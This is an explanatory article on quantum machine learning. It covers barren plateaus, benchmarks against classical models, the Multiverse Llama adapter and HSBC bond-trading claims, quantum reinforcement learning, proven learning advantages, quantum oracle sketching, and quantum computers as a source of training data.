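These times are for a single evaluation of one circuit. The plateau arises because the output depends on how well the input state lines up with the measurement traced backwards through the circuit. Both can be represented as directions in a space with 4ⁿ dimensions, where two arbitrary directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so most settings give nearly the same output.

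Researchers have found many ways to avoid barren plateaus, such as shallow circuits, built-in symmetries and small starting angles. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) examined eleven families of circuits with a proof that the variance shrinks no faster than a power of *n*. In every case, the relevant part of the calculation stayed within a small region of the enormous space, where a classical computer could also work.

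Suppose a circuit has 100 qubits in a row and three layers of gates between neighbours, and the program measures one qubit in the middle. The last layer can make the result depend on two qubits, and each earlier layer can add two more, so at most six qubits affect it. A classical simulation can ignore the gates that don't affect the result. If the qubits start in a simple state, it needs to track only 2⁶ = 64 amplitudes instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Because so few qubits affect the measurement, the circuit avoids the plateau but is also easy to simulate.

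If the input is itself a complicated quantum state, the classical program may first need measurements of that state from a quantum computer, but it can then do all the training alone. This result weakens the case for running the trainable circuit on a quantum computer, though quantum computers may still be useful as a source of data.

Cerezo and colleagues studied common designs one by one and did not prove a general law. They discuss several possible exceptions:

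- A circuit that starts near a good solution may have large gradients there, even if most of the landscape is flat. Training could then take it into a region where the classical simulation is no longer accurate, although this did not happen in standard tests of quantum convolutional networks, a common design for images.
- A simulation whose cost grows only as a power of the number of qubits can still be too slow to use, so a quantum computer might have a smaller, polynomial advantage.
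- Some models are easy to train classically but hard to draw samples from. A developer could train such a model on GPUs and use a quantum computer only to generate its output. Tomašev and colleagues report that a trainable generative model with a proved quantum advantage now exists.
- Quantum Boltzmann machines use a different kind of loss and rely on preparing quantum states at a set temperature, which is probably hard to do classically.
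- Cerezo and colleagues built an artificial circuit from a cryptographic problem that has no plateau and, if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, no efficient classical simulation.

The artificial example uses ideas from algorithms like Shor's, which also handle exponentially large states. The designers of those algorithms planned the interference in advance, while training a variational circuit means searching for a useful interference pattern by trial and error. Nobody yet knows how to combine planned interference with this kind of training for an ordinary learning task.

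### Comparisons with classical models

Quantum models often outperform classical ones in the papers that introduce them. *Better than classical?* (Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld, 2024) reviewed 55 papers with the terms "quantum machine learning" and "outperform" in their titles or abstracts. About 40 percent claimed that a quantum model had beaten a classical one, and only three found that it had not.

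Selective reporting could produce this pattern even if quantum models were worse than classical ones. Bowles and colleagues imagine that classical models score 0.65 on average and quantum models 0.55, with some variation in both. If 100 researchers each try 20 quantum models and publish only the best, the published quantum models average 0.74, so they appear better than classical models even though nobody has cheated.

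Bowles and colleagues compared 12 influential quantum models with standard classical ones on 160 small datasets. They simulated the quantum circuits, which had up to 18 qubits, so hardware noise did not affect the results. The classical models did better overall. Removing the entanglement from a quantum model often left its performance unchanged or improved it, and a classical computer can simulate circuits without entanglement at any size. The team works at Xanadu, a company that builds quantum computers, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

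They also criticised the usual test of recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. To fit the images into a few qubits, researchers often shrink them from 28 × 28 pixels to a much smaller size. At 4 × 4 pixels, about 70 percent of the test images also appear in the training set. Many papers only test whether the model can tell two digits apart, and a simple linear classifier can already distinguish 0 from 1 almost perfectly.

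Park and colleagues avoided that shortcut by using all ten digits. A classical layer compressed each image to 12 numbers, a 12-qubit circuit processed them, and another classical layer chose the digit. The classical layers had 9,550 parameters and the circuit had 15. The model got 79.1 percent right in simulation and 76.9 percent on a 127-qubit IBM chip, while a classical network of the same size got 82.2 percent. With only 75 test images, these differences may be due to chance. But simple classical networks trained on the full collection get more than 98 percent right, so the test gives no sign of a quantum benefit.

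*How Hard Is Quantum Advantage?* (Herbort, Sarauer and colleagues, 2026) tested quantum networks on a harder and more useful problem, with far more data. Climate models can't calculate in detail how water freezes, melts and condenses inside clouds, so researchers train networks to predict the effects. The team used 73 million training examples, each with ten inputs, such as temperature and pressure, and seven quantities to predict. They scored the networks by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. After 157 training runs to find the best design, the best quantum network scored 0.489, compared with 0.585 for the best classical network, which was better on all seven quantities. Training took about 18 hours for the simulated quantum network and less than five minutes for the classical one, though much of that difference comes from the simulation.

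The same experiment tested one of the main arguments for variational circuits. Herbort and colleagues suspect that they could have an advantage on some tasks because the number of frequencies grows exponentially with the number of encodings, while the number of parameters grows only linearly. But increasing the encodings to six helped only slightly, and a seventh made the results worse, possibly because of an early barren plateau. A circuit with 729 frequencies and a few hundred parameters cannot set each frequency independently, so the extra frequencies help only if the patterns the circuit can produce happen to suit the data.

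Other tests from 2026 also found no quantum advantage. *Benchmarking Quantum Kernel Support Vector Machines Against Classical Baselines on Tabular Data* (2026) tested a method in which a quantum circuit only measures how similar two data points are, and a classical program does the learning. In 970 experiments on nine datasets, none of the 29 comparisons between quantum and classical versions showed a statistically significant difference. An IBM chip gave almost the same similarity scores as the simulation, so hardware noise does not explain the lack of an advantage. The quantum versions improved faster with more data on six of eight datasets, but they did not catch up with the best classical method. In November, *Matched but Not Better* (2026) reported that quantum methods matched classical ones but did not beat them on six clinical datasets.

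*Classical SU(2) Models Match or Exceed Shallow Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) compares quantum circuits with classical networks to isolate what the quantum circuits contribute. The classical networks use quaternions, four-part numbers that describe the same rotations as single-qubit gates. On three image datasets, quantum circuits without entanglement scored 2.4 to 6.1 percentage points lower than these networks, and a circuit with entanglement scored lower still. One likely reason is that a quantum circuit passes on only a few measured averages, while the classical network keeps all its intermediate values. The comparison covers only shallow circuits, and images have no obvious quantum structure.

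The most favourable of these results comes from particle physics. *Beauty and charm jet identification with end-to-end training* (2026) compared how well a quantum circuit with 25 parameters and a classical network of similar size could identify the particles that produced sprays of debris in a collider. The circuit scored consistently above the classical network's average and seemed to need fewer examples. But the classical network's score varied with its random starting weights, and the difference in scores was within that variation.

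Matching the number of parameters is a reasonable way to compare designs, but it favours the quantum model when choosing which one to use. A classical network can have a million parameters and need very little computation, whereas each parameter in a quantum circuit adds two circuit evaluations to every gradient. The review *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that general-purpose circuits show gains mainly at small scale, and describes circuits guaranteed to be both trainable and hard to simulate as more promising.

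### The Llama experiment

In May 2026, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing announced that it had improved Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, using a 156-qubit IBM processor. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding 6,144 parameters reduced the model's perplexity by 1.4 percent, from 8.877 to 8.752. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 9 is like choosing among nine equally likely words.

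The added parameters form an adapter, a small trainable part inserted into a model whose other weights stay fixed. At one point in the network, the adapter takes a list of 4,096 numbers and divides it into 1,024 groups of four. For each group, the quantum computer does the following:

1. It loads the four numbers into the amplitudes of two qubits.
2. It applies a trained rotation, which has six parameters.
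3. It measures both qubits, and repeats the process 8,192 times to estimate the probability of each of the four readings.

A classical program takes the square roots of these probabilities to recover the sizes of the four new amplitudes. Measurement does not reveal their signs, so the program reuses the signs of the original numbers. The result goes back into the language model.

Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer can easily simulate these circuits. Each circuit multiplies a group of four numbers by a 4 × 4 table, which takes 16 multiplications. The 1,024 groups take 16,384 multiplications in total, compared with about eight billion for the rest of the model. The quantum processor needed just over three minutes to do this for the first token, and 4 hours and 24 minutes for a full run. The team presents the run as a test of whether the hardware can do the job, and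 claims no computational advantage.

The team calculated the perplexity figures classically because measuring perplexity over a large text on the quantum processor would have cost too much. It also trained the adapter entirely on classical computers, so the title of Live Science's *Scientists trained an AI model using an IBM quantum computer* is misleading. When run on the quantum processor, the adapted model again correctly answered two questions that the original model got wrong, but these examples were hand-picked. The two models scored nearly the same on standard tests, with 69.5 against 69.3 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 70.4 percent each on a test of common sense.

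The preprint does not compare the Llama adapter with a classical adapter of the same size. Its main classical comparison is an ordinary matrix with 16.8 million parameters, which reduced perplexity by 3.3 percent. The Llama adapter achieved almost half that improvement with 6,144 parameters, but a classical adapter of that size might have done equally well. The team also trained the adapter on extra text, so we would expect some improvement from any adapter.

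The comparison is closer for SmolLM2, a much smaller language model. The team compressed it, which raised its perplexity to 35.31, and then used adapters in all 210 of its main layers to recover some of the lost performance.

| Added parameters | Ordinary matrices | Rotations with correct signs | Rotations with the quantum chip's sign rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 million | 34.23 | 34.36 | 34.38 |
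| About 1 million | 33.79 | 33.91 | 34.01 |
| About 4 million | 32.47 | 32.47 | 32.88 |
| About 8 million | 31.37 | 31.47 | 32.14 |

At similar sizes, ordinary matrices do as well as the rotations or slightly better, and in the last row they have somewhat fewer parameters. The version suited to the quantum chip does worst in every row because measurement loses the signs that a classical calculation would keep. All the figures come from noiseless classical calculations.

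Aizpurua and colleagues argue that larger circuits will bring the benefit. A circuit of 200 layers on 10 qubits needs about 2,000 settings, but it describes a rotation that would take about 524,000 numbers to write out in full. But a classical program can store the same 2,000 settings and apply the gates one by one, since 10 qubits have only 1,024 amplitudes. An advantage would require many more qubits, which would bring back the problems of computing gradients and avoiding barren plateaus. Noise is also a serious obstacle. In simulations of the IBM chip's errors, moving from two qubits to three raised the small model's perplexity above 1,000.

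In September, the company released Quasar 1.1, a coding model. According to Multiverse Computing's *Quasar 1.1 438B, the first AI model using quantum-generated data*, part of Quasar's training text came from a hybrid quantum language model that ran circuits on the same IBM processor. If those circuits were as small as the ones in the Llama experiment, a GPU could have produced equivalent text.

### HSBC's bond trades

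In 2025, HSBC and IBM announced a gain of up to 34 percent in predicting how likely a customer is to accept the price a bank quotes for a bond. This gain also came from adding a quantum step to a classical model. Ciceri, Cottrell and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced fill probability estimates in institutional algorithmic bond trading*, passed data about past requests through a circuit on an IBM chip and trained ordinary models on the output. The 34 percent is the largest relative gain in test scores, not the typical one. Fortune (2025) reports that the trial covered more than a million requests for 5,000 bonds and used historical data instead of live trades.

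Ciceri and colleagues suggest that noise contributed to the gain, which disappeared in noiseless simulation. Adding random noise to training data is a well-known way to stop a model from memorising it, and ordinary random numbers would be enough for that. IBM, however, describes the gain as one that classical computers could not reproduce, which makes it sound like a quantum advantage.

One possible defence, raised by a commenter on Aaronson's blog, is that the classical simulation could have missed something that the chip captured. The circuits had more than 100 qubits, too many to simulate exactly, so the simulation was an approximation. Another commenter argued that noise would be useful even without a speedup, for instance if it helped training escape barren plateaus. Aaronson replied in *HSBC unleashes yet another “qombie”* that anyone who looked systematically would find the same benefit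 from noise in "chicken entrails or sunspots". The analysis by Cerezo and colleagues supports his reply, because the noisy circuits they studied that avoid barren plateaus are also easy to simulate.

To show that the quantum chip mattered, researchers would need to compare it with a simulation that includes its noise and with classical models trained on randomly disturbed data. HSBC says the improvement is relative to the classical methods it was already using, which is a weaker test than a comparison with the best available methods.

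### Reinforcement learning with quantum agents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI closest to a system that teaches itself, because the agent learns from its own trials. The simplest quantum version uses a variational circuit to choose the agent's actions and leaves everything else classical. Skolik, Jerbi and Dunjko showed in *Quantum agents in the Gym* (2022) that simulated circuits can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart. Small classical networks learn the same task quickly. The quantum agent also has the same problems with gradients and plateaus as any other variational circuit.

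A more ambitious idea is to let the agent try many actions in superposition. Valeria Saggio and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 with single photons on an optical chip, in *Experimental quantum speed-up in reinforcement learning agents*. The agent had to find a rewarded action that it would initially choose only 1 percent of the time, so the amplitude of that action was 0.1. The experiment alternated between two kinds of trial:

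1. In a quantum trial, the agent sent a superposition of actions to the environment, which reversed the sign of the rewarded one. A mixing step like the one in Grover's search then raised its amplitude to about 0.3.
2. In a classical trial, the agent measured the photon to pick a single action and tried it. If it earned a reward, the agent became more likely to choose that action in future.

The first pair of trials, one quantum and one classical, had about an 8.8 percent chance of finding the reward, compared with 2 percent for two classical trials. The agent reached a success rate of 37 percent after about 100 trials on average, while a classical agent needed about 270. The advantage shrinks as the agent improves. Once it succeeds about 40 percent of the time, two classical trials earn as much reward as one of each, so it should stop using quantum trials.

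The speedup is real when measured in trials, but the environment was part of the same chip. The researchers had programmed it to recognise the rewarded action and reverse its sign. The speedup requires an environment that responds to all the actions together and keeps no record of which one the agent took. An ordinary environment cannot do that. If a robot tried to turn left and right in superposition, its motors, the floor and the surrounding air would almost immediately carry traces of the direction. This would destroy the superposition, just as collisions do for ions in the brain, and the robot would make one random turn. Customers, websites and financial markets also retain records of what an agent does.

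Simulated environments are more promising. A fault-tolerant quantum computer could run a game, a physics simulation or a program that checks proofs, and reverse every step so that no record remained. Suppose a language model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 attempts to find a success to learn from, while a quantum search would need about 80 rounds. But each round would have to run the language model and the checker on the quantum computer, forwards and backwards, with billions of weights available in superposition. GPUs can make the 10,000 attempts in parallel, so the quantum search would face the same crossover problem as other quadratic speedups.

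## Where has a quantum advantage in learning been proved?

Theorists have proved that quantum computers can do some kinds of learning with far fewer resources than classical computers. They may need exponentially fewer experiments when the data are quantum states, and exponentially less memory when the data are ordinary records. Neither result speeds up the training of a neural network, and quantum neural networks have yet to beat good classical models on ordinary data. Classical AI could still benefit if quantum computers supplied it with data about molecules and materials.

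### Learning from quantum experiments

In a conventional experiment, someone measures a physical system and a classical computer analyses the readings. Measurement destroys most of the information in a quantum state, so the experimenter has to choose what to measure before knowing what will matter. Alternatively, the experimenter can move the state into a quantum memory, where a quantum computer can process several copies together before measuring them.

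*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) proved that this can reduce the number of experiments exponentially. In one example, a hidden pattern assigns one of three possible measurement directions to each of *n* qubits. Each individual reading is a random +1 or −1. If the experimenter measures all the qubits along their hidden directions and multiplies the readings, the product has the same sign in 97.5 percent of experiments. If even one direction is wrong, the product is random too. For 20 qubits there are 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, possible patterns.

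Once the measurements are over, someone names two candidate patterns, and the learner has to say which is the real one. With two copies of the state in memory, a quantum computer can prepare for this as follows:

1. It pairs each qubit in one copy with the matching qubit in the other.
2. For each pair, it checks whether the two readings would agree along each of the three directions, without finding out the readings themselves. Quantum physics forbids exact readings along several directions at once, but it allows these comparisons.
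3. It stores the results as ordinary data and repeats the process with new copies.
4. When the candidates arrive, a classical program multiplies the comparisons along each candidate's directions. For the real pattern the product is +1 about 95 percent of the time, and for the other it is +1 half the time.

About ten pairs of copies are usually enough, however many qubits there are. The learner can test any candidate pattern against the same records, so it doesn't need to know the pattern in advance. However, the method doesn't reveal whether the original product was usually +1 or −1.

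Huang and colleagues proved three separations of this kind. The table gives the number of experiments, leaving out constant factors.

| What the learner wants | Measuring one copy at a time | With quantum memory |
|---|---|---|
| The size of one property from a huge set of candidates | At least 2ⁿ | A fixed number |
| A property of the main component of a noisy state | At least 2^(*n*/2) | A fixed number |
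| An approximate model of a physical process | At least 2ⁿ | A power of *n* |

For 20 qubits, 2ⁿ is about a million. No amount of classical computing power can reduce these numbers, because the separate measurements never collect the necessary information. This makes the results more secure than the quantum speedup for factoring, which would disappear if someone found a fast classical factoring method.

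Ewin Tang's dequantization of principal component analysis does not contradict the second row, because it requires a program to be able to look up entries of the data matrix precisely. For an unknown quantum state, that lookup would take exponentially many measurements.

The team tested the first task on Google's Sycamore processor with up to 40 qubits, half for the system and half for the memory. They trained a small neural network on simulated results for systems of fewer than eight qubits, then used it to interpret real results for systems of up to 20 qubits. Although the processor misread 3 to 7 percent of its qubits, the quantum method reached 70 percent accuracy with far fewer experiments than the proven minimum for any conventional strategy. The conventional method they ran for comparison could not reach that accuracy within 5,000 experiments on systems of ten or more qubits.

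In a second test, a program had to sort unknown physical processes into two groups according to whether they had a certain symmetry under time reversal, without being told which process belonged where. It separated the groups clearly with data from the quantum-enhanced experiments but failed with data from conventional ones, although both kinds of experiment used each process 1,000 times.

The states and processes in these tests came from the same chip that analysed them. A real application would need a sensor that captures a quantum state from the outside world and a device that transfers it intact into a quantum computer. According to Tomašev and colleagues, most of today's quantum sensors rely on single particles or large collections of independent ones, while the largest proven savings involve states of many particles. They add that nobody yet knows which practical problems would benefit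 from the exponential savings.

Theorists have reduced the requirements somewhat. *Exponential separations between learning with and without quantum memory* (2021) concludes that a quantum computer with fewer than a hundred qubits could already help experimenters. *Exponential learning advantages with conjugate states and minimal quantum memory* (2024) finds exponential savings with very little memory in a setting closer to the sensors that physicists hope to build. The savings require measuring a state jointly with its complex conjugate, in which the imaginary part of every number has the opposite sign. For one important type of noisy process, *On the Fundamental Resource for Exponential Advantage in Quantum Channel Learning* (2025) shows that the memory needs enough qubits but doesn't have to be strongly entangled with the system.

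These results could matter a great deal for scientific instruments. They don't apply to text, images or recorded measurements, because those have already lost any quantum information that a quantum memory could have preserved.

### Generative models

A generative model learns from examples and then produces new ones, as language models do with text. Quantum computers can draw random samples from some distributions that classical computers apparently cannot, but for years nobody knew how to train a quantum model to do this efficiently. Training ran into barren plateaus or many poor solutions that no small change could improve.

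In *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems*, Huang, Broughton and colleagues (2025) designed a family of models that avoids both problems. Each model takes a string of bits as input and produces another string at random. The more zeros the input contains, the harder it is for a classical computer to imitate the output. A classical program can efficiently work out the circuit's settings from training data that include outputs for many different inputs. Generating new outputs for the hardest inputs still requires a quantum computer, if standard conjectures about computational difficulty are true. Circuits that are easy to train are usually also easy to simulate, but these models are an exception.

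The team ran the models on a Google processor with 68 qubits. Each physical qubit stood in for 12 qubits in the model, so the largest model had 816. At larger sizes, the quantum models matched the target distribution much better than the two classical models tested, a transformer and a set of decision trees. But Huang and colleagues don't expect the 816-qubit model to be beyond classical simulation. To estimate what size would be, they translated an earlier 67-qubit sampling experiment into the form of their model, where it corresponds to 34,304 qubits. They calculated that about a million samples would be enough to train a model of that size. A quantum computer could collect them in seconds and would still outperform a leading supercomputer running for about 18,000 years.

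The researchers generated the training data with a quantum circuit of the same kind as the model, using settings they had chosen in advance. The quantum model therefore started with the right form, while the transformer had to learn it. No one knows whether any useful dataset has this form, and the researchers call the search for one an important next step. They also want models that handle ordinary numbers as well as bits.

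Quantum Frontiers gives a reason to doubt that hard sampling tasks matter to AI. The output of a random quantum circuit usually looks featureless, and running the circuit again gives a list of outputs that seems unrelated to the first. No experiment could confirm a prediction about such data, so it contains no pattern that a classical AI system fails to learn. A useful quantum generative model would need a distribution that is hard to sample and has features somebody cares about.

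### Quantum oracle sketching

Most attempts to apply quantum computers to ordinary data depend on QRAM, a proposed memory that would read many items in superposition. In *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) avoid QRAM with a method called quantum oracle sketching, which never stores the dataset. An oracle here is a circuit that gives a quantum algorithm access to data, like the circuit that identified the solution in the two-qubit search.

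That search can also show how the method works. The circuit had to change the amplitude of 11 from 1/2 to −1/2 and leave the other three alone. An amplitude is a complex number, so one can picture it as an arrow, and turning the arrow by 180 degrees reverses its sign. Suppose the computer receives 400 random samples, each consisting of one of the four readings and a label that says whether it is the solution:

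1. A sample arrives, such as "11, solution" or "01, not a solution".
2. If the label says "solution", the computer turns the amplitude of that reading by 1.8 degrees. Otherwise it does nothing.
3. It discards the sample and waits for the next one. The quantum state is the only record of what has arrived.
4. After 400 samples, 11 has come up about 100 times, so its amplitude has turned by about 180 degrees. The small rotations have together done the work of the recognising circuit.
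5. The algorithm carries on with its next operation, such as the mixing step. Whenever it needs the data again, it builds another oracle from fresh samples.

The result is approximate. In 400 samples, 11 typically comes up between 91 and 109 times, which makes the angle wrong by up to about 16 degrees. More samples with smaller rotations reduce the error.

Random inputs normally destroy a quantum state's coherence. For random rotations in general, the number of samples needed for one oracle grows as the square of *N*, the number of possible data items, and this growth would cancel any advantage. In this method, each rotation affects only one reading, so errors in different readings cannot compound, and the number of samples grows only in proportion to *N*. Zhao and colleagues extended the method to noisy and changing data, and to the vectors and sparse matrices that algorithms like HHL need.

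An algorithm that uses the data *Q* times has to build *Q* oracles. Each must also be *Q* times more accurate, because the errors add up. The total number of samples is therefore proportional to

*NQ*²/*ε*,

where *ε* is the error allowed at the end. With a million possible items, 100 uses and an error of 0.1, this comes to 10¹¹ samples, ignoring constant factors. Zhao and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the factor *Q*². It rules out any benefit for Grover's search, where *Q* is about √*N* and the total grows as *N*². A classical program that simply waits for the solution to appear needs only about *N* samples.

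The last problem, as with HHL, is getting a useful answer out of the amplitudes. Zhao and colleagues use a version of classical shadows. The computer prepares the state many times and measures it each time in a different, randomly chosen way. From the compact record of settings and readings, a classical program can later estimate many properties of the state. Ordinary shadows can lose the plus or minus sign that separates a positive film review from a negative one, so the new version compares the state with a reference to preserve the sign. The finished model is classical and can make any number of predictions without the quantum computer.

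### What the theorems prove

Zhao and colleagues proved an advantage for three tasks. The first is estimating a property of the solution to a system of linear equations, such as the heat given off by part of an electrical network. The second is sorting items into two classes with a linear classifier, which assigns each item a class based on the sign of a weighted sum of its features. The third is dimension reduction by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the items differ most and gives each item's position along it.

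| Task | Qubits needed | Samples needed | Classical memory that is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system with *N* unknowns | A power of log *N* | About *N* | *N*^0.99 |
| Classifying *N* items with *D* features | A power of log *D* | About *N* | *D*^0.99 |
| Dimension reduction for *N* items with *D* features | A power of log *D* | About *N* | *D*^0.99 |

The exponent 0.99 could be replaced by any number below 1. A classical machine within this memory limit cannot do the task with the same number of samples, even with unlimited time to process each one. If the data keep changing while the underlying rule stays roughly the same, the small classical machine needs superpolynomially more samples. The proofs are unconditional, so they don't depend on an unproven assumption such as the difficulty of factoring.

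Zhao and colleagues prove the limit on classical machines using problems whose useful information is spread over many blocks of about *N* noisy samples. A machine with *S* bits of memory can carry at most *S* bits from one block to the next. If it processes *M* samples, it crosses about *M*/*N* boundaries and can combine at most *SM*/*N* bits. A problem that classically requires *C* queries needs at least about *C* bits. The quantum method uses about *NQ*² samples, and a classical machine given that many needs at least about *C*/*Q*² bits of memory.

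A slightly more than quadratic advantage in queries is thus enough for an exponential gap in memory, as long as the quantum algorithm needs few qubits. For example, if *C* is about *N* and *Q* is about *N*^0.49, the classical machine needs memory of at least about *N*^0.02, while the number of qubits grows only as a power of log *N*. For the larger gap in the theorems, Zhao and colleagues use a problem called Forrelation, which asks whether lists of data are related through a Fourier transform. A quantum computer can solve it with a fixed number of queries, while a classical one needs almost *N*. They then show how to turn this problem into a linear system, a classification task or a dimension-reduction task.

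Earlier quantum algorithms had also saved memory on data that arrive one item at a time. *How to Design a Quantum Streaming Algorithm* (2024) describes exponential savings in memory, though not in running time, for several such problems. Zhao and colleagues went further by covering standard machine-learning tasks and data that arrive in random order.

Still, the proof that these problems are hard for classical computers applies to specially constructed datasets. The quantum method works on any dataset if the data are sparse, the equations are well conditioned and the items to classify are not too close to the boundary. Dimension reduction also needs a rough initial guess at the main direction. The team notes that any classical method that works in general must handle the difficult cases too. But a company with one collection of reviews only needs a method that works on that collection, and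 the theorems don't rule out a small classical one.

### Film reviews and blood cells

To estimate the practical saving, the researchers considered reviews from the Internet Movie Database and gene activity in about 68,000 human blood cells. They found the quantum method would need fewer than 60 logical qubits. Classical methods that store all the data needed about a million times as many units of memory, and classical methods that process the data as a stream needed about 10,000 times as many. Tests on newsgroup posts and chemical compounds gave similar results.

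The number of qubits is small because it depends on the logarithm of the size of the data. For classification, the formula is

2 log₂(*N* + 2*D*) + log₂(*s* + 1) + 4,

with each logarithm rounded up, where *s* is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column. To take made-up but plausible figures, 50,000 reviews with 100,000 different words and *s* = 20,000 would need 36 + 15 + 4 = 55 qubits. Doubling all three figures would add only three more.

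Nobody ran these 60-qubit calculations on a quantum computer or in simulation. The theory guarantees that, with enough samples, the quantum method reaches the same answer as an exact classical calculation, so the researchers did the classical calculation and reported its accuracy as the quantum method's. They did simulate the construction of small oracles, and the number of samples grew as predicted. In an earlier abstract, Zhao and colleagues wrote that they "validate" the advantage on real data, but they changed this to the more careful "provide evidence" in the revised paper.

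The revised paper also adds stronger classical methods for comparison. Two of them use part of their memory to track the most informative words or genes. The better of the two raised accuracy by up to 6.9 percentage points when memory was moderately tight, but by no more than 0.2 points at the largest sizes. With fewer than 10,000 stored numbers, none of the streaming methods matched the quantum method's accuracy on the reviews, the blood cells or the newsgroup posts. The researchers left methods tailored to a particular dataset for future work.

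### How much the saved memory is worth

The comparison counts one logical qubit as equal to one stored number, although the qubit is vastly more expensive. A million times 60 is 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at four bytes each. A phone with 8 gigabytes of memory could hold them more than thirty times over. The streaming methods need only ten thousand times 60 numbers, or 2.4 megabytes, and the minimum of 10,000 numbers that the researchers report takes up 40 kilobytes. On datasets of this size, the memory that the quantum computer would save costs almost nothing.

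The quantum method would probably also take much longer. It has to read all the data, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a classical computer with enough memory has a comparable running time in theory and may be faster in practice, because its operations are faster. They also expect the quantum method to need more samples. A simple estimate from their theory gives around 10⁸ passes through the data if the signal that separates the classes is very weak. The classical streaming methods came close to their final accuracy within tens of passes. At one microsecond per review, 10⁸ passes through 50,000 reviews would take 58 days. The researchers caution that the estimate could be far too high, since a classifier can get the label right without calculating the signal accurately. Checking this would require a full simulation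 of the circuits.

The researchers argue that the method would be useful for data streams that are too large to store. Their example on Quantum Frontiers is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which produces petabytes of data an hour. Physicists keep perhaps one event in 100,000. A small quantum computer could in principle process the whole stream and learn from the events they now have to throw away. A classical machine with too little memory might need many repeats of an expensive experiment to get the same result.

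This is a better use than film reviews, but the quantum computer would have to keep up with the data. One petabyte an hour is about 280 gigabytes a second, so a machine that took in a kilobyte every microsecond would miss more than 99 percent of it. Many of the small rotations can be done in any order, so Zhao and colleagues hope to run many of them in parallel, though this would take more hardware. The need for extra samples is also more serious here, because data that is not stored cannot be read again. And the physicists would have to decide in advance what to look for, since the final quantum state is useful only for the question they designed the algorithm to answer.

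According to a post on Quantum Frontiers, 300 logical qubits could outperform a classical machine built from every atom in the observable universe, but this would also require datasets and processing time on the scale of the universe. Reading 10⁸⁰ samples at a billion per second would take 10⁷¹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

An independent study of the method, Markidis's *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026), found further practical problems. New data must be able to control a quantum program while it is running, but most current services accept a complete program, run it and return the results. The quantum state must also survive until the last sample arrives, which for a long stream means full error correction. Even turning one amplitude can require many gates, because the computer has to check every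 qubit of the address.

Markidis therefore built the oracles on a classical computer beforehand and tested them on matching DNA sequences by the short fragments they contain. Relatively few samples were enough, and the program could merge repeated rotations of the same amplitude into one. But the circuits were still too long for today's quantum computers. Preparing them in advance also gives up the proven memory advantage, because the classical computer has to store a description of the circuit.

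For AI developers, the larger limitation is the choice of tasks. Linear classifiers and principal component analysis are useful but much simpler than the neural networks behind modern AI. Quantum Frontiers says that the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models. Storing those models' training data is not a serious obstacle, since the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example take up about 32 terabytes and fit on a few hard disks. Developers struggle to fit weights and intermediate results into the fast memory next to each GPU, but none of the theorems covers training a deep network.

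Tomašev and colleagues speculate about a different use, in language models, which can consider only a limited amount of text at once. They imagine adding a module with fewer than 300 logical qubits that keeps a trace of everything the model has ever processed. They note that there would be limits on what kinds of questions one could ask it and how often. By Holevo's theorem, nobody could extract more than 300 bits from 300 qubits. Such a module might recognise a broad pattern across years of text, but it could not store the text for later retrieval.

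### Quantum computers as a source of training data

In the remaining proposal, AI still runs on classical hardware, but quantum computers calculate its training examples. This works because predicting a quantum system's behaviour from a few known cases can be much easier than calculating it from scratch.

Suppose a complicated quantum circuit has one adjustable angle, *x*, in a single rotation gate. A classical computer may be unable to simulate the circuit, but the average reading always has the form *a* + *b* cos *x* + *c* sin *x*. If the average readings on a quantum computer are 0.7 at 0 degrees, 0.5 at 90 degrees and −0.1 at 180 degrees, then *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2. The formula then gives 0.1 at 270 degrees, and a pocket calculator can work out the reading at any other angle without simulating the circuit.

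Real materials behave in a similar way when only a few quantities vary. Their properties usually change smoothly with pressure, composition or the distance between atoms, so a model can fill in the gaps between known cases. Tomašev and colleagues cite several proofs that simple classical models, given suitable training data, can predict quantum systems thought to be hard to simulate. The data can come from classical shadows, which capture the important properties of each quantum state with far fewer measurements than the exponentially many needed to describe it in full.

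The approach becomes harder as the number of adjustable settings grows. A circuit with 20 independent angles can have 3²⁰ coefficients, or about 3.5 billion, instead of the three above. A model then needs some further regularity, such as each property depending mainly on a few nearby settings. Some problems have no regularity that a classical model is known to exploit. Theorists believe that factoring, for instance, would remain hard even for a classical program that had seen many solved examples.

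Classical data can also be insufficient for learning in physics. Some learning tasks require a quantum computer to hold several copies of a state in memory, as in the hidden-pattern experiment. Measuring each copy immediately to create a classical dataset loses the advantage. Some physical signals may also be too complex for any practical classical model to learn. The main example on Quantum Frontiers is Google's measurement of how information spreads through random quantum circuits. Nobody knows how common such signals are in nature.

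Chemistry and materials science have the most to gain. Quantum Frontiers gives two well-known examples of problems that classical methods have not solved. One is FeMoco, the cluster of atoms that an enzyme uses to turn nitrogen from the air into a form living things can use. The other is the Fermi–Hubbard model, a simplified description of electrons on a grid that may help explain superconductors. Quantum Frontiers suggests that AI might already be able to solve such problems if it had enough accurate examples to learn from. Laboratory experiments are often too slow, difficult or unreliable to provide those examples.

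Tomašev and colleagues suspect that this will be quantum computers' first contribution to AI with a real-world effect. A competing classical method uses neural networks to represent quantum states directly and search for the one with the lowest energy, without any quantum data. That method still struggles with large systems of strongly interacting electrons, where quantum calculations would be most valuable.

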